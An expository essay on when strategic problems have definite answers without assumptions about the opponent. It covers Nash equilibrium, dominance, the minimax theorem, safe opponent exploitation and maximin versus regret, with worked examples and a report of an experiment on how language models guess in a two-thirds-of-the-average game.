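# When a Strategic Problem Is Well-Posed Without a Model of the Other Player

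## What makes a strategic problem well-posed

A strategic problem is a choice whose result depends on what someone else chooses. Two firms setting prices face such a problem, as do two drivers approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Game theory is the mathematical study of these choices. Its methods usually assume something about the other player, such as that it is rational or holds certain beliefs. An agent that meets a stranger may have no grounds for such an assumption. It can then know the rules and payoffs exactly and still have no definite answer about what to do.

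Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. Some strategic problems meet this standard without any assumptions about the opponent, but others meet it only if the agent assumes a lot.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A description of a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. In the simplest kind of game, all players choose simultaneously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that "simultaneously" means that no player learns another's move before choosing, even if they move an hour apart.

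A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action at every point where the player might have to move. In a game where all players move once, simultaneously, a strategy is just an action. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities, such as heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. Its value is its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* used these elements to define a game for any number of players. His *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) added the assumption that each participant acts independently, without collaborating.

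A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. For two players with strategies s₁ and s₂ and payoffs u₁ and u₂, this means that u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, s₂) for every alternative t₁, and u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, t₂) for every alternative t₂. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomize over their actions.

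### Three example games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

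| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect in the only equilibrium, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
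| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with the stag hunt, in which two hunters have set out after a stag and lost track of each other. Neither can catch the stag alone, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has three equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, both go for a hare, or each goes for the stag with probability 3/4.

### Hadamard's conditions for a decision rule

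The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the three conditions for a well-posed problem in 1902, with the differential equations of physics in mind. They carry over to games if one thinks of a decision rule as a procedure with inputs and an output. The inputs are the payoffs and an opponent assumption, meaning whatever the rule takes for granted about the other player. The output is a strategy. The conditions then become:

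- Existence: the rule returns at least one strategy for every game it covers.
- Uniqueness: it returns only one.
- Stability: a small change in the payoffs, or in the opponent assumption, changes the output only a little.

"Play your part of a Nash equilibrium" is the obvious candidate for such a rule. It satisfies existence by Nash's theorem, but it fails uniqueness because some games, such as the stag hunt, have more than one equilibrium.

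Stability is more complicated. Suppose the payoff for hare rises from 3. Hunting the stag together remains an equilibrium as long as that payoff is no more than 4. At 4.01 each hunter would gain 0.01 by switching to hare, so a tiny change in one payoff has eliminated an equilibrium. A theorem in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) shows how to avoid this problem. The method allows each player to fall short of a best response by some small amount, takes the approximate equilibria of games ever closer to the original, and only then shrinks the allowance to zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, what remains is exactly the original game's set of equilibria. However, this result applies to the set as a whole, and a player still has to choose one strategy from it.

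Small changes in beliefs can matter as much as small changes in payoffs. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) gives an example in which two players choose numbers x and y. The first player's payoff is −x²y² and the second's is −y². The second player will choose 0, and if the first is certain of this, every x gives a payoff of 0 and there are infinitely many equilibria. If the first player has the slightest doubt about y, only x = 0 is a best response, so a little uncertainty leaves a unique answer and rules out the equilibria that depended on perfect certainty.

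It is tempting to secure uniqueness by adding a tie-breaking rule that selects one equilibrium in every game. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, show what this costs. They consider three requirements on a method for solving games:

- The names of actions make no difference. If two actions always give everyone the same payoffs, a player can divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them has no other effect.
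- If the method allows the same strategies in two games, it also allows them when a coin toss decides which of the two games the players are in and they must choose before the toss.
- If one action pays strictly more than every other action whatever the others do, the player uses it with some positive probability.

Returning every Nash equilibrium is the only method that always gives an answer and meets all three requirements. Crescenzi (2025) derives the same set from four different axioms in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of requirements.

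In a simple coordination game, two players each choose left or right, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Swapping the names "left" and "right" for both players leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that ignores names cannot recommend left to both without also recommending right to both. If the rule must give one answer, that answer can only be for each player to toss a coin. Each then earns 1/2 on average, although matching on either choice would earn each of them 1.

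### A definite payoff and a definite action

A problem can have a definite payoff without having a definite action. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026), every two-player zero-sum game has a single average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second can keep the first from exceeding. In matching pennies, this payoff is 0.

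The best action is less definite. In matching pennies, heads, tails and every mixture of them earn 0 against an opponent who mixes evenly. In any mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between earn the same payoff, since each must be a best response to the other player's strategy. Some zero-sum games also have several equally good mixed strategies. For example, if a player in matching pennies has two identical coins, it can split its 50% chance of heads between them however it likes. Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, therefore describes the optimal strategies of zero-sum games as settled "up to ties".

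Ties of this sort are harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. They can be harmful in the stag hunt, where a hunter who follows the stag equilibrium catches nothing if the other hunter follows the hare equilibrium.

The two notions also differ in stability. Let p be the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, and hare has a payoff of 3. The best available expected payoff is the larger of the two, which changes continuously with p, but the best action switches from hare to stag at p = 3/4. Stag's expected payoff is 2.96 at p = 0.74 and 3.04 at p = 0.76, so the wrong choice at either value loses only 0.04 on average. A hunter who chooses stag because they estimate p at 0.76 loses 2.2 on average, compared with choosing hare, if the true chance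 is 0.2.

### The missing number

The best choice in the stag hunt therefore depends on whether p exceeds 3/4, and the payoffs don't determine p. Thinking harder about the other hunter does not obviously help, because that hunter's choice depends on its own estimate of what the first will do, which depends on its view of the first hunter's estimate, and so on. This reasoning is consistent whether each hunter expects stag at every step or each expects hare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that with two or more equilibria the equilibrium concept "loses much of its appeal", since some further mechanism has to lead the players to expect the same one.

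A game with only one equilibrium is not automatically well-posed either. Andersson and colleagues note that even in such games, common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality does not generally give players clear guidance. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *When all is said and done, how should you play*, also doubt that players should always play a unique equilibrium.

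### Why there is no best player

The commenter cousin_it rejected the idea that a sufficiently clever strategy could do well against everyone, arguing that there is "no best player of multiplayer games". Which player does best depends on which other players exist, and so does any theory for picking the best player. The comment appears under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a forum post mainly about the failings of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent settles its whole policy before taking in any evidence.

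Another commenter supported this with a short no-free-lunch argument, which holds that no method wins everywhere. When a game has several equilibria, different opponents may aim for different ones, so the best strategy depends on the opponent. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who goes for the stag with probability x earns 3 + x on average against someone who always hunts stag, and 3 − 3x against someone who always hunts hare. The first payoff is highest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0, so no single value of x is best against both.

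The post's author accepted the argument but considered it a bad way to think about game theory. Nash equilibrium assumes that players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, and the existence of several equilibria is a reason to doubt this. The author also pointed out that even an agent acting alone has no strategy that is best in every environment. Decision theory handles this by identifying the best strategy given the agent's uncertainty, and the author wanted a theory of games that did the same, without a special kind of reasoning for other agents. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly held that other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as chance events and natural disasters are.

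The no-free-lunch argument still holds after this reply, because it requires only two opponents who behave differently, but the reply changes the kind of answer worth looking for. Once a hunter has a value for p, there is a best strategy given that value (or a tie, at exactly 3/4). We then have to explain why the hunter should hold one value of p rather than another.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know its opponent's private facts, such as what the opponent wants, or which strategy the opponent will choose. Andersson and colleagues use the standard terms "structural uncertainty" for the first kind of doubt, which is about the game itself, and "strategic uncertainty" for the second, which is about behavior.

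Learning the other player's private facts is sometimes enough to predict what that player will do. If catching a hare is worth 5 to the other hunter, hunting hare is its better choice whatever the first hunter does, so the first hunter does best to hunt hare too. But if hare is worth 3 to both hunters, as in the table, each can know everything about the other's payoffs and still not know what the other will do.

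The two kinds of ignorance also compound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other hunter has the unusual taste for hare. Even if a hunter with ordinary tastes goes for the stag with probability 0.9, the overall chance of stag is only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is below the threshold. An ordinary hunter would have to choose stag more than 93.75% of the time to make stag the better choice. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that, in a game played only once, only a player's final estimate of the opponent's behavior matters, and that the player can average out its other opinions in reaching that estimate. An agent can handle its doubts about private facts this way, but it still needs some estimate of how each kind of opponent behaves.

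### What an agent can assume about its opponent

When an equation is ill-posed, mathematicians often add an assumption, such as that the solution is smooth, and solve the resulting problem. Assumptions about the other player serve the same purpose in games. The table below lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and gives what each contributes to the stag hunt.

| Assumption about the other hunter | Consequence in the stag hunt |
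|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules of the game | Hare pays 3 for certain; stag pays 0 or 4 |
| A set of possibilities, such as a chance of stag between 0.8 and 1 | Stag pays at least 3.2 on average, so stag is better; a range from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave the matter open |
| Probabilities, such as a 0.6 chance of stag | Stag pays 2.4 on average, so hare is better |
| Rationality, which is common knowledge between the hunters | Both actions remain possible, because each is a best response to some reasonable belief |
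| Shared traits, such as reasoning so alike that both choose the same action | The comparison is between 4 and 3, so stag is better |
| Its code | If the agent can work out the other's move from the code, it matches that move |

The order is only approximate. Assigning probabilities to the opponent's moves is enough to solve the stag hunt, but assuming common knowledge of rationality is not, even though it is lower in the table. The probabilities can be a bare guess about behavior. Common knowledge of rationality is a substantial claim about how the opponent thinks, but in this game it rules out none of the opponent's moves.

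Nash equilibrium rests on a stronger assumption than its popularity might suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what players need to know for different solution methods to apply. A player can rule out an action that always pays less than another if it is rational and knows its own payoffs. To rule out the opponent's inferior actions as well, it must also know the opponent's payoffs and that the opponent is rational. Each further round of elimination requires players to know more about what the other knows. For an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, the condition is that each player knows what the other will choose. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so players could reach an equilibrium in other ways, such as through habit or long experience of one another, though strangers who meet once have neither.

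## Checking whether the game can be solved without a model of the opponent

Some games have an answer that does not depend on who the opponent is, so it makes sense to look for one before trying to predict the opponent. An agent can first check whether one of its actions beats all its others whatever the opponent does. If none does, it can check whether the game has only two players with exactly opposed interests. In that case, a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 gives each player a payoff it can secure.

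### Deleting dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, gives a strictly higher payoff against everything the opponent could do. An agent can rule out its own dominated actions, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing anything about the opponent's payoffs or rationality.

When a single action survives, as defecting does here, the problem is well-posed with almost no assumption about the opponent. Defecting is worth at least 1 more than cooperating in every case, so it remains the better action even if each payoff changes by less than 0.5. The agent does assume that its own choice doesn't affect the opponent's action. That is reasonable for strangers who choose separately, but it can fail if the opponent reads the agent's code before choosing.

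If the agent has no dominated actions of its own, it can look for the opponent's. In the next game, neither of the row player's actions dominates the other.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Bottom | 9, 1 | 9, 0 |

The column player always gets 1 from left and 0 from right, so right is strictly dominated. If the row player crosses it out, top gives 10 and is the better choice. However, this relies on the column player's rationality. If the column player chooses right by mistake with probability q, top gives 10 − 110q on average, which is more than 9 only when q is below 1/110, or about 0.9%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players in the standard theory of games with unknown payoffs never consider that an opponent might choose irrationally.

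Deleting one player's action can make some of the other player's actions dominated, so the process can continue for many rounds. Each round requires a stronger assumption about what the players believe about each other. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the required assumption is common belief in rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on.

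### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66⅔. A guess above 66⅔ never does better than 66⅔ itself and sometimes does worse. (This is weak dominance, since both guesses can lose. Deleting the higher guess therefore also assumes that the player gives some chance to the cases where the difference matters.)

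If nobody guesses above 66⅔, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and if nobody guesses above 44.4, it cannot exceed 29.6. After ten rounds of elimination, the highest remaining guess is 1.7. Only 0 survives every round, so the theoretical answer is 0.

People who guess 0 usually lose, because other players seem to reason for only a few steps. They often start by assuming that random guesses would average 50. Two thirds of 50 is about 33, two thirds of that is 22, and the next step gives 15. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, reports that the most common human guesses fall between about 22 and 33. A player who expects an average of 30 should guess about 20.

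Kim used the game to see what language models assume about their opponents. The experiment tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in October 2025. The prompt had three versions, describing the other players as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Kim ran each version 50 times per model, for 4,200 trials in all. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower numbers against AIs than against humans. The table gives the median guesses for that group and for four individual models.

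| | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 21 models | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 21 had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. So most of the group gave the theoretical answer only when the prompt described opponents they could expect to carry their reasoning through to the end.

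Kim interprets the pattern as evidence of self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models expected AIs to reason more deeply than people. The words "like you" lowered the median guess in only 8 of the 21 models, although in 12 of the others it was already 0 and could not go lower. Kim cautions that the results come from one game and may depend on the wording of the prompts.

The models did not play against anyone, so the experiment shows what they assumed about their opponents but doesn't test those assumptions. Kim's data allow a rough check. If all 28 models played one game together and each made its average guess for AI opponents, the overall average would be about 8.6 and the target about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with 5.25, and o1 would lose with the theoretical answer, 0. A few models that reason less deeply are enough to make that answer lose, even when every player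 is an AI.

### The minimax theorem

Many games, such as matching pennies, have no dominated actions. But matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, and these have their own solution.

Suppose the row player had to announce its mixed strategy x before the column player chose a strategy y. The column player would pick whatever was worst for the row player, who could get at most max_x min_y u(x, y), where u is the row player's expected payoff. If the column player had to announce first, the row player would get min_y max_x u(x, y). Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the second number is at least as large as the first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game they are equal:

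max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

This common number is the value of the game, the average payoff that the row player can guarantee and the column player can cap.

Sometimes the players can reach the value without randomizing. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* give an example in which the top row pays the row player 4, 3 or 5 and the bottom row pays 6, 2 or 1, depending on the column. The top row guarantees at least 3, and the middle column never pays more than 3, so the value is 3.

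In general, the row player can find its strategy with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even when there are thousands of actions. Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff from row i and column j, and let xᵢ be the probability of playing row i. The program is:

- Maximize v.
- For every column j, require x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v.
- Require the probabilities x₁, …, xₘ to be at least 0 and to add up to 1.

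Checking the columns one at a time is enough, because the payoff from a mixture of columns is an average of the columns' payoffs, and an average is never below the smallest number in it. The column player has a corresponding program, which finds the smallest w for which some mixture of columns keeps every row's payoff at or below w. The duality theorem of linear programming shows that the two programs have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem. Neither program contains information about how the opponent thinks.

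Here is a small game to work through by hand. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| Row one | 3 | −1 |
| Row two | −2 | 1 |

By itself, row one guarantees only −1 and row two only −2. If the row player chooses row one with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

- 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against column one
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column two

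The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal. They are equal at p = 3/7, where both are 1/7. If the column player chooses column one with probability 2/7, each row has an expected payoff of 1/7, so the row player cannot guarantee more than that, and the value of the game is 1/7.

The solution is also stable under small changes in the payoffs. If each payoff changes by at most e, each strategy's guarantee changes by at most e, and so does the value. A strategy that was optimal for the old payoffs therefore still guarantees at least the new value minus 2e. For example, if the −1 in the table becomes −0.9, the best p moves from 0.429 to 0.435 and the value from 0.143 to 0.174. A player who stays at p = 3/7 still guarantees 0.143.

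### Why any optimal strategy will do

The players of a zero-sum game do not need to coordinate on which optimal strategies to use, and a short argument shows why. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then:

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first and third steps hold because the row player is choosing a best response, and the second and fourth hold because the column player is. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore x does as well against y′ as x′ does, and y′ holds x to the same payoff as y does. So (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, and by the same argument, so is (x′, y).

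*Strictly Competitive Games* shows that a player may not need to know the opponent's exact payoffs. In a strictly competitive game, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other, though the gains and losses need not be equal. If such a game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, a player can work out its equilibrium strategy from its own payoffs alone.

### What the minimax solution still assumes

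The guarantee of 1/7 holds whatever the opponent wants and however it thinks, but it requires the agent to have listed all of the opponent's possible actions and to keep the result of its randomization secret. An opponent who saw the result before moving would answer row one with column two and row two with column one, and the agent would lose 11/7 per round on average.

Calling the minimax strategy optimal, rather than safe, requires an assumption about the opponent. Against someone who always plays column one, the minimax strategy earns an average of 1/7 of a point per round, while always playing row one earns 3. Over 100 rounds, that is about 14 points versus 300. The minimax strategy earns the same average against every opponent in this game because both columns give it the same expected payoff, so it gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes.

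A column player who always plays column one may be rational, since column one is its best response if it believes that the row player will choose row two. Minimax is sure to be a best choice only if the opponent is rational and has accurate beliefs about the agent's strategy. Such an opponent would never let the agent earn more than the game's value of 1/7, because it would know that it could do better by switching to its own minimax strategy. Minimax earns the agent at least 1/7, so no other strategy can do better against this opponent.

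A player who plays safe can still place poorly in a competition. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, reran a programming contest in rock-paper-scissors, where the minimax strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. The entrants were 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents and one that chose at random. Each program played 1,000 games against every other. The random player could not lose on average to anyone, but it placed 20th of 25 because most of the others won points from weak opponents and it did not.

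### Exploiting mistakes safely

Exploiting an opponent is risky because the opponent can change strategy. An agent that always plays row one to exploit an opponent who plays column one loses 1 per round once the opponent switches to column two. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) found a way to exploit some mistakes without falling below the value of the game on average. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

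The idea is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at 0. In each round it may use any strategy whose worst-case payoff is no more than k below the value v. After a round in which it used the mixed strategy x and the opponent chose action b, it updates the budget:

new k = old k + u(x, b) − v

The formula uses the expected payoff of x against b, so a lucky draw from the agent's own randomization does not count as a gift.

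For example, we can give the worked game a third column that pays the row player 1 in either row. The value remains 1/7 because the column player has no reason to use the new column. Suppose the column player uses it anyway in the first round, while the row player is using its minimax strategy.

1. The row player earns 1, which is 6/7 more than the value, so its budget becomes 6/7.
2. It can now choose row one with probability 6/7 instead of 3/7. Its worst case in the second round is −5/7, which would bring its total for the two rounds to 2/7, exactly twice the value.
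3. If the opponent instead plays column one in the second round, the row player expects 16/7, and its budget grows to 3. It can then afford to play row one every time, since the worst case of −1 is only 8/7 below the value.

Without the third column, the method cannot start. The other two columns both yield exactly 1/7 against the minimax strategy, so no mistake by the opponent can add to the budget. Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem. To exploit a predictable opponent in these games, an agent must risk getting less than the value of the game.

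The agent can keep that risk small with McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, which adds a smaller allowance to the budget each round. With the allowances they used, the agent's total expected loss over 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors is at most about 7.5 points, however badly it predicts its opponent. When they added the algorithm to each of the 24 prediction programs, 15 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower.

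*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total loss need not grow with the number of rounds. Its algorithm starts by playing the minimax strategy almost entirely and gives more weight to a learning method whenever minimax appears to be doing badly. If the minimax strategy uses every action, the total expected loss compared with minimax is at most 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, or 5 points in the worked game, where payoffs range from −2 to 3. Against an opponent who always plays column one, the average payoff still approaches 3 per round. The proof of these winnings covers opponents whose choices do not react to the agent's. Ganzfried and Sandholm, by contrast, guarantee safety but not any particular amount of winnings.

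Another option is to set a fixed limit on the expected loss in each round. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, did this in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Their agent models the opponent from observed play and computes a counter-strategy. Before using the counter-strategy, the agent calculates its expected loss against the most damaging possible opponent and discards it if that loss exceeds the limit. An inaccurate model can then reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push the expected loss past the limit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent won 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence before deviating from equilibrium. With the same opponent model but no check, the expected worst-case loss reached 13.6 times the limit.

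All of these methods rely on the value of a zero-sum game as a baseline. They use a model of the opponent to decide how to win more, but don't need one to limit their losses.

### Three players or shared interests

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, write that Nash equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. Adding a third player to a zero-sum game is enough to lose that justification. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them, and nobody pays if all three match. The payoffs always add up to 0.

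Everyone showing heads is one equilibrium, and everyone showing tails is another. If the first player shows heads while the others show tails, the first player loses 2. The equilibria are therefore not interchangeable, and a player has to know which one the others are following.

The players' guarantees also do not sum to the total payoff. Against two others who might act together, a player can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves it the odd one out half the time and guarantees only −1 on average. The three guarantees sum to −3, but the actual payoffs sum to 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantees always sum to 0, so neither player can expect more than its guarantee against an opponent who plays well. Here 3 points are left over, and who gets them depends on how the players behave.

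The problem arises because two of the players can share interests. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. If we add such a bystander to the stag hunt, the payoffs sum to 0, but the hunters face the same decision as before. A general solution for three-player zero-sum games would therefore have to solve every two-player game. Jeary and Turrini say that which strategy counts as optimal is an open question even in very small zero-sum games with more than two players.

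When the players share interests, the worst case is also no longer a good prediction of what the other player will do. In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the agent most also helps its opponent most, so a capable opponent has a reason to bring it about. In the stag hunt, an agent can still compute its maximin value, the 3 it gets from hunting hare, but the other hunter gains nothing by making the agent go hungry. If the other hunter abandons the stag, that is most likely because it is unsure the agent will hunt stag too.

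## Choosing for the worst case or the least regret

When players share some interests, the worst case is no longer a good forecast, but an agent can still use it to choose. A hunter with no idea how likely the other hunter is to go for the stag can compare its strategies by the least each could earn, or by the most it could regret choosing each one.

Maximin picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Minimax regret picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a choice earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Let u(x, b) be the agent's expected payoff when it uses the mixed strategy x and the opponent chooses action b. The two rules are:

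- Maximin: choose x to maximize min_b u(x, b).
- Minimax regret: choose x to minimize max_b [max_a u(a, b) − u(x, b)], where a ranges over the agent's own actions.

Neither rule uses probabilities or the opponent's payoffs. In a finite game, each rule always has a solution, and a linear program like the one for zero-sum games finds it.

### Three answers to the stag hunt

Suppose a hunter goes for the stag with probability x.

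| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 3 + x | 3 − 3x |
| Best available payoff | 4 | 3 |
| Regret | 1 − x | 3x |

The lower of the two payoffs is 3 − 3x, which is highest at x = 0, so a maximin hunter always hunts hare and gets 3. The first regret falls as x rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 1/4. A hunter who follows minimax regret hunts stag a quarter of the time and has an expected regret of 3/4 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who believes there is an 80% chance that the other will hunt stag expects 3.2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so always hunts stag.

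All three answers are definite, but they disagree because each rule treats the missing probability differently. The maximin hunter acts as if it were certain that the other will hunt hare. Minimax regret corresponds to a belief of p = 3/4. At that value the expected regret is 3/4 whatever the hunter does, while at any other value the hunter has a choice with expected regret below 3/4.

The rules also lead to different payoffs when both hunters follow the same one. Two maximin hunters earn 3 each, and two hunters who both expect stag earn 4 each. Two who follow minimax regret earn only 2.5 each on average, because they often go for the stag alone. If either knew the other was using minimax regret, it would put the chance of the other hunting stag at 1/4 and hunt hare instead.

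### When equilibrium pays no more than the guarantee

In the stag hunt, hunters who play maximin give up the extra point they could earn together. In some games, such as the one below, equilibrium play offers no such gain over the maximin guarantee.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell one of the players would gain by switching, so an equilibrium must involve mixing. If the column player chooses left with probability q, top gives the row player an expected payoff of 4 − 2q and bottom gives 6q. Both equal 3 when q = 1/2. A similar calculation for the column player shows that the row player must also choose each action half the time. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player an expected payoff of 3.

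The row player can guarantee the same amount without relying on an equilibrium. If it chooses top with probability r, it gets 6 − 4r against left and 4r against right, and both equal 3 when r = 3/4. The column player can likewise guarantee 3 by choosing left with probability 1/4. The row player's equilibrium strategy is riskier because it yields 4 against left but only 2 against right.

The two payoffs match because the column player's even mixture, which makes the row player indifferent, is also the strategy a hostile column player would use to minimize the row player's best payoff. By the minimax theorem, this minimum equals the row player's maximin value.

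The economist John Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" and argued that rational players should use maximin in them. In 1972, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a similar game with different numbers. In an equivalent version given in *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), the row player's equilibrium strategy is a 3/4 to 1/4 mixture. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. Such games are not especially rare. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) reports that when the players use all their actions in equilibrium, maximin can guarantee the equilibrium payoff under fairly general conditions.

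The argument for maximin is that it is safer than the equilibrium strategy. If the column player follows the equilibrium, the row player gets 3 from every strategy and so loses nothing by choosing maximin. If the column player does something else, maximin still yields 3, while the equilibrium strategy may yield as little as 2. But the equilibrium strategy may also yield as much as 4, so the argument does not show that maximin yields more on average.

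The main objection to maximin is that players who expect it from each other have a reason to depart from it. If the row player expects the column player to choose left a quarter of the time, top gives an expected payoff of 3.5, more than the 3 that maximin guarantees. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) derives Nash equilibrium from the requirement that if a theory prescribes a choice for every player and all of them know the theory, none should want to depart from it. Maximin doesn't meet that requirement here. But the argument assumes that the players share a theory. Strangers may not, and maximin guarantees the row player 3 even then.

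Equilibrium also has a problem in this game, which van Damme traces to Aumann and Maschler, among others. In equilibrium, both actions give the row player the same expected payoff, so it has no reason of its own to choose each exactly half the time. It would do so only to keep the column player indifferent.

Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) gives the best-known answer to this difficulty. Suppose each player has a tiny private bonus or penalty, with equal probability, for its first action. If the column player chooses left half the time, top and bottom differ for the row player only by this bonus or penalty, so it chooses top when it has the bonus. The column player cannot see which one the row player has, so it puts the chance of top at 1/2, and it chooses between left and right in the same way. Neither player randomizes; each has a definite reason for its choice,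 and the mixture describes the other player's uncertainty about that choice.

This explains why players might end up with the equilibrium proportions, but it doesn't make the equilibrium strategy safer. A row player who follows its bonus still averages about 2 against someone who always chooses right. In a 2002 laboratory experiment by Morgan and Sefton, subjects sometimes favored maximin and sometimes equilibrium play.

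Minimax regret gives yet another result, an even mixture of top and bottom. Against left, the row player's regret is 4 for top and 0 for bottom, and against right it is 0 for top and 4 for bottom. The even mixture is also the row player's equilibrium strategy, although the rule requires no assumption about how the column player reasons.

### What maximin costs when interests are shared

In every Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least its maximin value, since a player getting less could switch to its maximin strategy. But two maximin players may get more than their maximin values, so it does not follow that equilibrium players always do at least as well as maximin players.

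*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) compares what the players actually receive. One of its games has the following payoffs, which Seven (2026) also gives in the forum post *Maximin vs Nash*.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| Z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. The maximin strategy is Y with probability 5/8 and Z with probability 3/8, which guarantees 5.5. The average payoffs are:

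| | Against an equilibrium player | Against a maximin player |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player earns | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| Maximin player earns | 5.75 | 6.125 |

In a population of only these two kinds of player, paired at random, the maximin players earn more. This counts against an old economic argument that competition eliminates anyone who does not maximize. But the result depends on who else is in the population. A player who knew they faced a maximin player could always choose Y and earn 7.625.

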